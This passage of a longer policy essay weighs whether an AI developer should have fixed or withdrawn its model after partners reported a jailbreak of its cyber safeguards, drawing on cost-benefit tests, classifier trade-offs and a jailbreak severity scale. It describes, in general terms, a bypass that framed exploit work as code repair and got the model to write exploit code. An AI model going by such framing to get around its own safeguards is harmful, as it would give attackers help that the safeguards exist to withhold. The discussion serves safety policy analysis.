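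The International Court of Justice treated the French statements as a whole, and found that the qualifier in the June note did not limit what the president and defence minister said later. By analogy, a caveat in a technical document may do little to limit a claim that a chief executive keeps making without it. Anthropic repeated its caveat about jailbreaks on June 9, June 12 and June 30, so a critic would struggle to argue that the company had dropped it.

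### Safety emphasis as an admission

Sacks has a better argument, which does not depend on a promise. If Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic had publicly said, then Fable 5 became dangerous once Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards, and a company that has put a dangerous product on the market should fix it or withdraw it.

The duty here is the ordinary one not to endanger people, which a company owes to everyone whether or not it has promised anything. Anthropic's earlier statements are evidence of the danger, and officials could reasonably believe them because the company knows its model better than outsiders do. At launch, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Fable 5's capabilities "could be misused to cause serious damage".

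But that warning was about the model without safeguards, and bypassing them in one way doesn't remove them. A universal jailbreak would turn Fable 5 into something close to Mythos 5, and Sacks's conclusion would follow. If the jailbreak is narrow, whether the conclusion follows depends on which behaviour it unlocks.

Anthropic's later tests suggest that Amazon's bypass unlocked few capabilities that other models lacked. Anthropic reported on June 30 that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. These results are fairly strong evidence about what Amazon's researchers showed, but weaker evidence about what other people could do with the technique, because a demonstration shows only the minimum a method can achieve.

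A commenter on *American government takes down Claude Fable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that attackers need a universal jailbreak, since they could tailor one to a single target and switch to another jailbreak when it stops working. A universal jailbreak might also have been close. Anthropic disclosed at launch that Britain's AISI had "made progress towards one" in brief testing. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak but didn't mention AISI's progress.

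Anthropic's warning that people would find jailbreaks limits what the company promised, but it also shows that Anthropic released the model expecting some people to get past the safeguards. The company still had to decide how to respond when they did. It planned to watch for successful attacks and shut them down quickly, and it had begun keeping customer data for 30 days partly so that it could study jailbreaks. Under that plan, Anthropic should investigate a reported bypass and probably fix it.

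Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The admission supports the request for a fix much more strongly than the request for withdrawal. To justify withdrawal, officials also needed to show that attackers could do serious damage before a fix was ready.

### Hypocrisy without breach

A company that presents itself as unusually careful presumably gains customers, recruits and attention from policymakers in Washington. It can't complain when people judge it by the standard it has claimed. Fox Business reported that a senior official judged Anthropic this way in June, blaming the export controls on the company's "recklessness" and saying that it had damaged the government's trust.

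A public emphasis on safety entitles people to criticise Anthropic, but they still have to show that it fell below its own standard, and putting safety first is a different standard from doing what officials ask. One test is whether Anthropic would have accepted the same conduct from a rival. If it had ever demanded that OpenAI withdraw a model over a narrow bypass, its position in June would look inconsistent. On June 12 Anthropic argued that recalling models for such flaws would stop new releases across the industry. That argument treats all developers alike, though it also suited Anthropic.

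Failing to meet a standard one professes is hypocrisy, which is different from breaking a promise. When a company breaks a promise, the person it made the promise to can insist that the company keep it or release the company from it. Anyone can point out a company's hypocrisy, but doing so doesn't give them a right to a particular act. The company can also remedy the hypocrisy by claiming less instead of behaving better.

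A company's motives can make it hypocritical, but they don't determine whether it has broken a promise. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, posted that some things are "more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", according to ANI. If Anthropic kept Fable 5 online to protect its coming share sale while talking about safety, it was being hypocritical. But it broke a promise only if it had committed to granting such a request, whether its reasons for refusing were noble or greedy.

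Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, lists events from the six months before the shutdown that could support the hypocrisy charge. Amodei published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, and Anthropic weakened its safety pledge, called for a coordinated slowdown across the industry, filed to go public and released Fable 5. The call for a slowdown is in tension with releasing Fable 5, its most capable public model so far, unless Anthropic meant only a slowdown that its rivals would join. Weakening the pledge comes closest to a breach because it took back an earlier commitment, but that commitment was not about officials' requests. The release is weak evidence of hypocrisy, since Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to make such a model public once it had the safeguards.

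A harder criticism to answer is that Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, then objected when the government blocked a release. The two positions are consistent because Anthropic insisted on a proper statutory process. But people usually want such a law because they think companies should not make the final decision about the safety of their own models. If Anthropic believes this, it has a reason to give officials' concerns extra weight even before the law exists. It still need not treat a phone call as a substitute for the statute, because it asked for a fair process partly to protect against officials' mistakes.

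### Would this reward companies that say less?

If companies that talk publicly about danger take on duties that silent companies escape, they will stop doing so. Diplomats and lawyers had a similar worry about states. A 2006 report to the International Law Commission records the view that states should be able to make statements without "feeling constrained by the possibility of having to accept legal commitments".

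It would be a serious loss if companies stopped admitting risks, though not if they made fewer vague declarations about how much they care. On the day it released a model, Anthropic volunteered that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of it. If a company expects officials to quote such an admission as grounds for withdrawing the model, it has a good reason to leave it out, and users and outside researchers then know less about the risk.

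The best way to avoid imposing a stricter duty on companies that publish safety commitments is to base the duty on the danger and treat a company's statements only as evidence of it. A rival with an equally capable model and equally weak safeguards would then owe the public the same duty, whatever it had published. Its silence would only make the danger harder to prove, and outside testing can provide some of the missing evidence.

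If the duty depends on danger, the government also has to justify which model it targets. Anthropic maintained that GPT-5.5 had the capability shown in Amazon's report. If so, officials who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn should have been able to explain why they left GPT-5.5 alone. They could have said that Fable 5's underlying model was stronger, so a bypass might unlock more than Amazon had found. That would have been a respectable reason unrelated to Anthropic's brand.

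Companies would still face some pressure to say less about safety, because a company that never claims to be careful can't be accused of hypocrisy about it. But such a company also gives up the trust the claim might have earned.

### Who judges whether the company kept its word?

If Anthropic alone decides what "reliably prevent misuse" means, the condition it set in April hardly limits the company. According to ANI, Sacks complained that Anthropic had defended itself by calling the jailbreak minor when neither the partner who reported it nor the government agreed.

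He was right that Anthropic's opinion should not be final, but he wanted to replace it with the opinion of the party making the request. In the case that the International Court of Justice decided in 1974, Australia said that France had given no undertaking, and France did not accept that any rule obliged it to stop testing. The court deferred to neither side and formed its own view from what French officials had said and the circumstances in which they had said it.

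Anthropic and the White House had no such court on June 12. The closest substitutes were technical agencies, which seem to have given different impressions. The NSA reportedly warned the White House about Fable 5's guardrails, while CAISI's researchers, by Anthropic's account, later praised them. Sacks's description of what the government believed may have made it sound more united than it was.

The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could narrow such disagreements. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's bypass might score low on added capability but high on ease of discovery, because by Anthropic's description it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which others could easily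 think of. In its post, Anthropic doesn't say who would do the scoring.

### A duty to investigate and give reasons

A company that stresses safety should take a specific request about safety seriously, look into it and explain its answer, but it can refuse. This view is more plausible than holding that the company must comply or that it has no duty at all.

Scanlon's theory allows for a duty like this. Besides Principle F, it includes weaker principles that cover people who raise expectations without promising anything. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, explains that Principle F requires the speaker to do what the listener expects, while the other principles let the speaker instead warn the listener that she has misunderstood his intentions. If Anthropic let officials think it would act on any credible concern but did not intend to, it owed them at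 least that warning. Its admissions of danger add to the duty, because a company that knows what its model could do without safeguards can't ignore a credible report that someone has got past them.

In practice, the company would need to quickly put someone with authority on the phone, test the reported flaw, and tell officials what it had found and what it would do by when. While it investigates, it should also take precautions in proportion to the harm that would follow if the officials were right. Anthropic had options short of withdrawal. Fable 5 already sent requests flagged by its classifiers to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, including most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic could probably have sent most cybersecurity requests there too for a few days, though this would have annoyed many programmers.

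By the evening of June 12, Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration, compared the results with what other models could do, and published its reasons, which is a good deal for one day. If Amodei only asked for more time and information, as administration sources told Politico, Anthropic did less well, because officials who feared an attack that weekend needed some protection in the meantime. If the government gave no details of the threat, as an Anthropic source told Axios, it made Anthropic's job harder, because a company can't give a useful answer without those details.

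Some would go further and say that a company should withdraw the model first and argue afterwards, because Anthropic could restore Fable 5 after a weekend offline but nobody could simply undo an attack on a power grid. This argument is persuasive when officials share their evidence, or when a technical agency vouches for it to the company. A general emphasis on safety does not commit a company to comply without either, since any official who mentioned national security could then switch off a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

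Some reasons for refusing a request are easier to check than others, which matters if, as a sceptic might say, a company can always find a reason. Anyone with Amazon's report and access to Haiku 4.5 could test Anthropic's claim about the exploit, and Anthropic would look foolish if the claim were false. If a company says only that it takes safety seriously and disagrees, officials have nothing to check.

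Anthropic made part of this duty explicit in its June 30 undertaking. It now owes the government an investigation and a notice because it promised them, but it did not say who decides which jailbreaks are "significant".

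## When do technical limits justify refusing?

If a company owes officials reasons for refusing a request, some of those reasons will be technical. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that nobody can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and that it had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign. It also disclosed that its eventual fix blocked harmless requests more often.

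A developer that objects on technical grounds may be claiming that the requested act is impossible, that it can't be done in the time given, that it can be done but would have drawbacks, or that it is pointless because other products do the same thing.

### What each claim can excuse

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so true impossibility fully excuses a developer, but only from the impossible act. On June 12 Anthropic wrote that perfect jailbreak resistance was probably "not currently possible for any model provider". That is a good reason to refuse a demand for a model with no jailbreaks, and a partial answer to David Sacks, who held Anthropic responsible for patching every vulnerability "big or small". It is not a reason to refuse a request to block one known technique.

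Being unable to fix a model doesn't justify refusing to withdraw it. Anthropic could always switch Fable 5 off, and did so within five hours of receiving the directive. According to Sacks, officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal, so Anthropic needed a reason for refusing each. If a fix is impossible, the case for withdrawal may even be stronger, because a dangerous flaw would stay open for as long as the model was online. Anthropic accepts something close to this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which lists the lack of any near-term mitigation as a reason to rate a jailbreak as more severe.

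A company that says it has too little time to comply can be excused for delay, but it still has to say how long it needs and what it will do in the meantime. People close to Anthropic described a deadline of ninety minutes, which is probably too short to train and test a new classifier but may well be long enough to switch a model off.

A company that refuses a government request because of cost admits that it could comply. It then has to say how large the cost is and who would bear it, so that others can compare it with the risk.

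The claim that an act is pointless could justify the most refusals, because it applies to withdrawing a model as well as to fixing it. If five models offer attackers the same dangerous help, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would protect nobody, and all five stay online. A government can avoid this by asking all five developers at once, so the argument works better as a complaint about being singled out than as an objection to the request itself.

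### Could Anthropic fix the flaw?

The clearest claim that a fix was impossible came from Katie Moussouris, an outside expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report. Moussouris founded the firm Luta Security, created early bug bounty programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behaviour in the report "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defence. She argued that the researchers had succeeded with the kind of request that defenders make every day, so removing the capability would make the model worse at repairing software.

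Moussouris is well qualified and appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. But Anthropic chose her, and she had signed the open letter against the controls. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, pointed out that a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws.

By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so Moussouris was wrong if she meant that nobody could block it. She may have meant that nobody could remove the underlying ability, which remains in the model because a classifier only intercepts requests and answers. She was right about the side effects, since Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

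The 99% figure applies to one technique, and even there a persistent attacker might get through. If the classifier missed 1% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The real risk is probably much lower, because Anthropic also watches for patterns of misuse and, by its account, what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

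The fix arrived within 18 days of the June 12 calls, which would badly weaken a refusal based on impossibility. But Anthropic argued publicly that the flaw did not merit a recall, and a source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything. The 18 days better support a claim that a fix needed more time. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Anthropic probably could not have finished a fix that afternoon. Saying so would have excused the delay, but the only way to reduce the risk over the weekend would then have been a pause, or at least tighter limits on cybersecurity requests.

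The engineering work took at most eighteen days, and may have taken less, because the two sides were also negotiating. The date the controls ended also doesn't show when the flaw stopped being a concern. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report in Reuters that Anthropic said the controls ended after it had put safeguards in place. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter relied on Anthropic's promises to coordinate with the government and on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

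CAISI's view of the safeguards is public only through other people's accounts. Anthropic reported that CAISI praised them highly, while the US official reported that CAISI at first wanted further fixes. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be very strong in general and still fail against one technique.

An outside test in July supports the general claim. The research group FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four frontier models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI published the results a month after Anthropic introduced the new classifier, so they are weaker evidence about the safeguards in place on June 12.

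### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic faced a harder technical limit when it tried to carry out the directive's ban on foreign nationals, because it could not reliably identify them. An internet address suggests where a user is, and a payment card suggests where they bank, but neither shows citizenship. Anthropic could hardly have collected and checked passports from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. Developers also often can't see who is using a product that a business customer has built on their model.

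Anthropic still had to obey the order despite this limit, which meant cutting off every American as well, because that was the only sure way to exclude every foreigner. The order even affected the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

A differently worded order might have avoided the problem, at least for Mythos 5. When Lutnick partly reopened that model on June 26, he allowed named organisations to use it, including their foreign employees, so Anthropic presumably had to check only which organisation an account belonged to. A list of organisations would have helped much less with Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for.

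Developers will find it harder to give this excuse again. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. After months of warning, a developer could still object that identity checks are expensive and intrude on users' privacy, but those objections wouldn't show that it was technically unable to comply.

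### What a stricter classifier costs

A classifier can miss a harmful request (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Anthropic deliberately accepts extra false positives by setting its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. It calls the range of probably harmless requests that get blocked the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

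Users noticed the restrictions at launch. When a reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the system handed the question to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused or rerouted some test prompts. An awkward side effect of this safety measure is that outsiders know less about what the model can do.

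False alarms also add up quickly when harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a model receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. The developer's classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of benign ones. The developer replaces it with a stricter one that catches 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 3% of benign ones.

| Hypothetical result | Looser classifier | Stricter classifier | Change |
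|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped, out of 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 9 more |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 | 9 fewer |
| Benign requests blocked, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | 29,970 | 19,980 more |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 9.0% | 3.2% | |

The stricter classifier misses only a tenth as many harmful requests, but it produces 2,220 extra false alarms for each additional harmful request it stops. Whether that is justified depends mostly on what the nine additional requests it stops would have led to. Inconveniencing many programmers is justified if those requests would have helped someone shut down hospitals, but not if they asked about flaws that any scanner can find. It also matters how much a false alarm harms the user. With Fable 5, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead, which is worse than an answer from Fable 5 but better than none.

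Moussouris thinks even this is too much for defenders. She argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that need AI's help will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic's June 30 post gives no figure for the extra false alarms, so it is hard to tell how much the fix slows defenders.

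Making a classifier block less readily means it wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones. Better training can reduce both kinds of mistake over time. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, and says it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests.

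A similar improvement to the stricter classifier in the example would cut its false alarms from 29,970 to about 4,500, less than half the looser classifier's total. A developer that resists a fix because of false alarms should therefore say how long it expects the problem to last.

### Could other models do the same?

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos. But Anthropic said the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and its tests of other models support this.

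| Task in Amazon's report | Models that Anthropic named as able to do it |
|---|---|
| Identify the same software flaws | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 |
| Write the same demonstration of how to exploit one flaw | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the security experts behind the open letter agreed, saying other commercial and open-source models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi, could reproduce the results. US export controls on Anthropic do not stop an attacker from using a Chinese model.

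Anthropic's results are strong evidence against the claim that Amazon had demonstrated Mythos's full abilities, but the tasks were too easy to show how much more the technique could do. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The known flaws may have been described in the models' training data. A more informative experiment would have applied the technique to difficult, unpublished flaws that Mythos can find and weaker models can't, but Anthropic's June 30 post doesn't describe such an experiment.

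Amazon's report also describes a case in which Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic called what the bypass unlocked routine defensive work. But its own list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, published in July, treats repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign and developing exploits as a high-risk use that should be blocked. The safeguards therefore appear to have missed something they were meant to block, even if a much weaker model would have written the same code.

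Later evidence suggests that attackers can get a good deal of help without jailbreaking the best-protected models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests by the company Scale AI with 1,849 prompts that sought help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gave answers that broke the testers' rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%. These figures measure how often the models gave forbidden help, not how capable that help was, so they don't show that an open-weight model could replace Fable 5 in a difficult attack.

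Responding to the complaint that the administration had singled out Anthropic, an official told Axios that it did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. It is reasonable to worry about what the underlying model might do, but the demonstration officials had on June 12 showed only capabilities that weaker models also had.

### Scoring a jailbreak

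Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale partly to give developers and governments common terms for discussing such disagreements. It published an early draft in July, after consulting its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures, starting with capability gain. If that score is zero, they stop there and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise they add up the four scores to get a minimum level, which they can raise if, for example, a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical unknown flaw in widely used software.

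In an invented case, a student discovers that an unusual wording gets a public model to list the weaknesses in old web shops. The method works on dozens of programs at the first attempt, and the student posts it on a forum. Free scanners already report all of these weaknesses.

| Measure | What it asks | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero, because free scanners do the same |
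| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | Fairly high |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI does it take to turn the method into an attack? | Fairly high |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the method? | Full marks, because it is public |

The student's jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy and popular it is. If the weaknesses were instead serious and only top experts could find them, capability gain could score its maximum of 4, and the other measures would count. The jailbreak would then probably be near the top of the scale. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's own example of CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

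A jailbreak can also become less severe over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, and no other tool could find it then, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes a similar point about thresholds for AI models, noting that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

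The scale therefore rates a jailbreak CJS-0 if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other products, however easy it is to find. This rule is sensible in principle, because such a jailbreak does little harm. It also suits Anthropic, which had argued in June that other products do the same. If that was completely true of Amazon's bypass, the bypass would be CJS-0.

When a scale rates jailbreaks by what they add to existing tools, the rating depends on which tools count. FAR.AI found that it could break Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards for under $300. If a jailbroken Gemini counts as an existing tool, the developers with the weakest safeguards make jailbreaks of everyone else's models look less severe. If it doesn't count, the scale may exaggerate what a new jailbreak adds.

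A scale is also of limited use if developers apply it only to themselves. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, in his experience, labs listen to reports but contest their severity, set their own timelines for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee they will act.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four measures. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Under CVSS, a software maker and an outsider can each score the same flaw and see where they differ. If they had had a similar system in June, Anthropic and the NSA could at least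 have found out whether they disagreed about what Amazon's bypass had already done or about what it might do next.

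## When do commercial reasons justify refusing?

A developer that can do what a government asks may still refuse for commercial reasons. Withdrawing a model cuts off customers and loses sales, and it may send users to rivals that face no such request. A developer may fear that letting officials test a model will expose its trade secrets. Its directors may also think they owe it to shareholders to refuse.

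Almost any safety measure costs money, so judging a company's commercial reasons for refusing requires a standard for how much cost is enough to excuse it. British safety law has had such a standard since 1949.

### A test from British safety law

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether securing an underground mine road against collapse was "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner can justify leaving out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the sacrifice far outweighing the risk.

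The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses this test to judge whether companies have made risks "as low as is reasonably practicable". As a formula, a company must take a measure if

C ≤ k × Δp × H

C is what the measure costs the company, Δp is how much it lowers the probability of the harm, and H is the size of the harm in money. A company must be prepared to spend k times the expected benefit, where k is the disproportion factor.

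The courts have not fixed a value for k. HSE inspectors use rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says a factor above 10 is unlikely. In its example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Over 25 years, the expected harm is valued at £9,283, so with a factor of 10 the company might have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

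As an invented example, suppose officials ask an AI developer to withdraw a model for two weeks while it repairs a safeguard. The withdrawal would cost the developer $200 million (C). The attack that officials fear would do $50 billion of damage (H), and the withdrawal would reduce its probability by 0.1 percentage points (Δp), so the expected benefit is $50 million. The developer has to bear costs of up to k times that benefit. It may therefore refuse if k is 3, which sets the limit at $150 million, but must withdraw the model if k is 10, which sets the limit at $500 million.

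The answer also changes with the estimate of Δp:

| Estimate of Δp | Expected benefit | Spending limit if k = 3 | Spending limit if k = 10 | Must the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5m | $15m | $50m | No |
| 0.1% | $50m | $150m | $500m | Only if k = 10 |
| 1% | $500m | $1.5bn | $5bn | Yes |

A developer and a government could easily disagree about Δp by a factor of ten or more. Frontier models are too new for anyone to calculate how often they lead to disasters. Officials may have secret intelligence about who is planning an attack, while the developer knows more about its own model and how people use it. The two sides may also disagree about what attackers would do without the model. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, which would put Δp close to zero. An official who thought that the same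 technique could unlock the full abilities of Mythos would estimate a much higher figure. Each side also has a motive to skew its estimate, because the developer bears the cost of a withdrawal and officials take the blame for an attack.

HSE deals with some of this uncertainty by making the company prove its case. It expects companies to test how far their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more. If a company's costs exceed the limit by less than that factor, HSE does not find the case for refusing compelling. In the example, a developer that relied on k = 3 would not have a compelling case, because its costs are only a third above the limit. If the true Δp were 0.3%, it would have to withdraw the model.

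The test is a useful yardstick, but it has no legal force over an American company responding to a White House request. Its origins are a little awkward even in Britain, since Edwards was a personal-injury claim that predates the 1974 act HSE enforces, as SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out. Regulators still rely on it, and Britain's rail regulator, ORR, lists the case among the keywords of its guidance for inspectors, *Assessing whether risks on Britain’s railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025).

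HSE also doesn't let a company rely on a calculation alone, or use one to justify an intolerable risk. Without these limits, an AI developer could excuse almost anything by claiming that the probability of disaster was tiny.

### Customers and revenue

Anthropic came close to citing harm to customers on June 12, when it objected to recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people used. Under HSE's checklist, a company can't count costs that fall on other people, such as members of the public. This rule stops companies from padding their estimates, but it seems too strict for a product that people rely on directly. For example, somebody should count the cost to a hospital when its software team loses its main tool.

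HSE's guidance counts harm to others when a safety measure moves a risk instead of removing it. Its example is a ventilation system that protects workers by pumping fumes outside, where the public breathes them in. The added risk to the public reduces the system's benefit. Similarly, if security teams need a model to find and repair flaws in their software, withdrawing it makes some attacks more likely. Δp should then be the net reduction in risk, which could be negative.

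Harm to customers is a stronger reason for refusing if the withdrawal is long and they have no alternative. Anthropic's other models stayed online in June, so most people lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best Claude model. That loss would hardly justify refusing to withdraw Fable 5 for a weekend if officials had good evidence of a serious threat. It would be a better reason to ask for notice, or for an exemption for hospitals and security teams. An attack might also harm customers, so a company can't assume that they would all want it to refuse.

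Lost revenue is a legitimate part of C, but companies can easily overstate it. HSE counts the business losses from a shutdown only if the company can't recover them. An oil company that stops production for repairs still has the oil, so it can count little more than the cost of the delay. By the same reasoning, a developer whose customers pay monthly might lose little beyond refunds and the customers who leave for good during a two-day withdrawal. A developer that charges for each use would lose more, though some customers would probably do the work later.

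HSE does not accept a company's inability to afford a measure, or the prospect of an unprofitable project, as a reason to refuse, because it wants all companies to meet the same standard. Under that rule, a developer that is losing money or about to sell shares would get no extra allowance. Developers already bear large safety costs when they choose to. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that can absorb that should be able to explain why a less expensive measure is too much when officials request it.

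Lost revenue is a stronger reason to object to a permanent ban than to a temporary withdrawal. In the rare cases where a business could not exist without a risky design, HSE's guidance is to ask how the company can make the design safer rather than to stop the business.

### Trade secrets

Trade secrets are mainly a reason to refuse access for testing, because a developer can switch a model off without revealing anything. Anthropic's own rules for outside reviewers suggest that trade secrets are not a very good reason to refuse that access.

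Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets it leave trade secrets out of the risk reports it publishes, as long as it discloses that it has removed something. Outside reviewers, who must keep what they learn confidential, see almost everything. Anthropic will withhold material from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, for instance if sharing a secret would endanger Anthropic's right to treat it as confidential. It expects to do this rarely, and says it would not withhold something merely because it is sensitive or might leak.

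If Anthropic can work with private reviewers on these terms, it would need a special reason to refuse a government tester that accepted the same terms. The government testers CAISI and AISI have already seen Anthropic's unprotected models and internal documents.

A developer could well have a commercial reason to refuse a government agency's request to test its model. The agency might have poor security, or ask for the model's weights when it could run the same tests remotely. Governments also buy AI, and a developer might not want the officials who negotiate its contracts to see its trade secrets. The developer can ask for named testers, a secure room or a ban on sharing the results with procurement officials. It has good grounds to refuse only if the agency rejects reasonable conditions.

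### What directors owe shareholders

Directors might also argue that the law obliges them to put shareholders first. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors of an ordinary corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders and can consider other people's interests only as a means to that end, as Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. Even these directors could agree to a costly request if they concluded that the goodwill of officials, or avoiding responsibility for a disaster, was worth more in the long run than two weeks of sales.

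Anthropic's directors have more freedom, because it is a public benefit corporation, as the website that carries Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes it. This is a for-profit company that has committed itself in its founding document to one or more specific public benefits. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance:

- the financial interests of shareholders;
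- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the founding document.

Practical Law (2020) gives employees, creditors, customers and suppliers as examples of the people affected. Potential victims of a cyberattack carried out with the company's model would presumably count too.

The statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets. It treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could easily meet this standard whether it withdrew a model at officials' request or refused to.

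A Delaware court applied the standard in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their studies, was running out of cash and accepted a rescue deal that let two of its lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who approved the deal, mainly for not looking hard enough for a better one.

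Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. Directors of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available when control of the company changes hands, but he held that this rule doesn't apply to a board that must balance three interests. The shareholders had also challenged only the search for better financial terms. They never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the other two interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

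The case did not concern safety, but the protection covers any decision that involves the balance. A court would probably be just as reluctant to overrule a board that gave up revenue to reduce a risk, provided the board had looked into the matter. Directors who decide within an hour or two of a phone call might find it harder to show they were informed, whichever way they decide.

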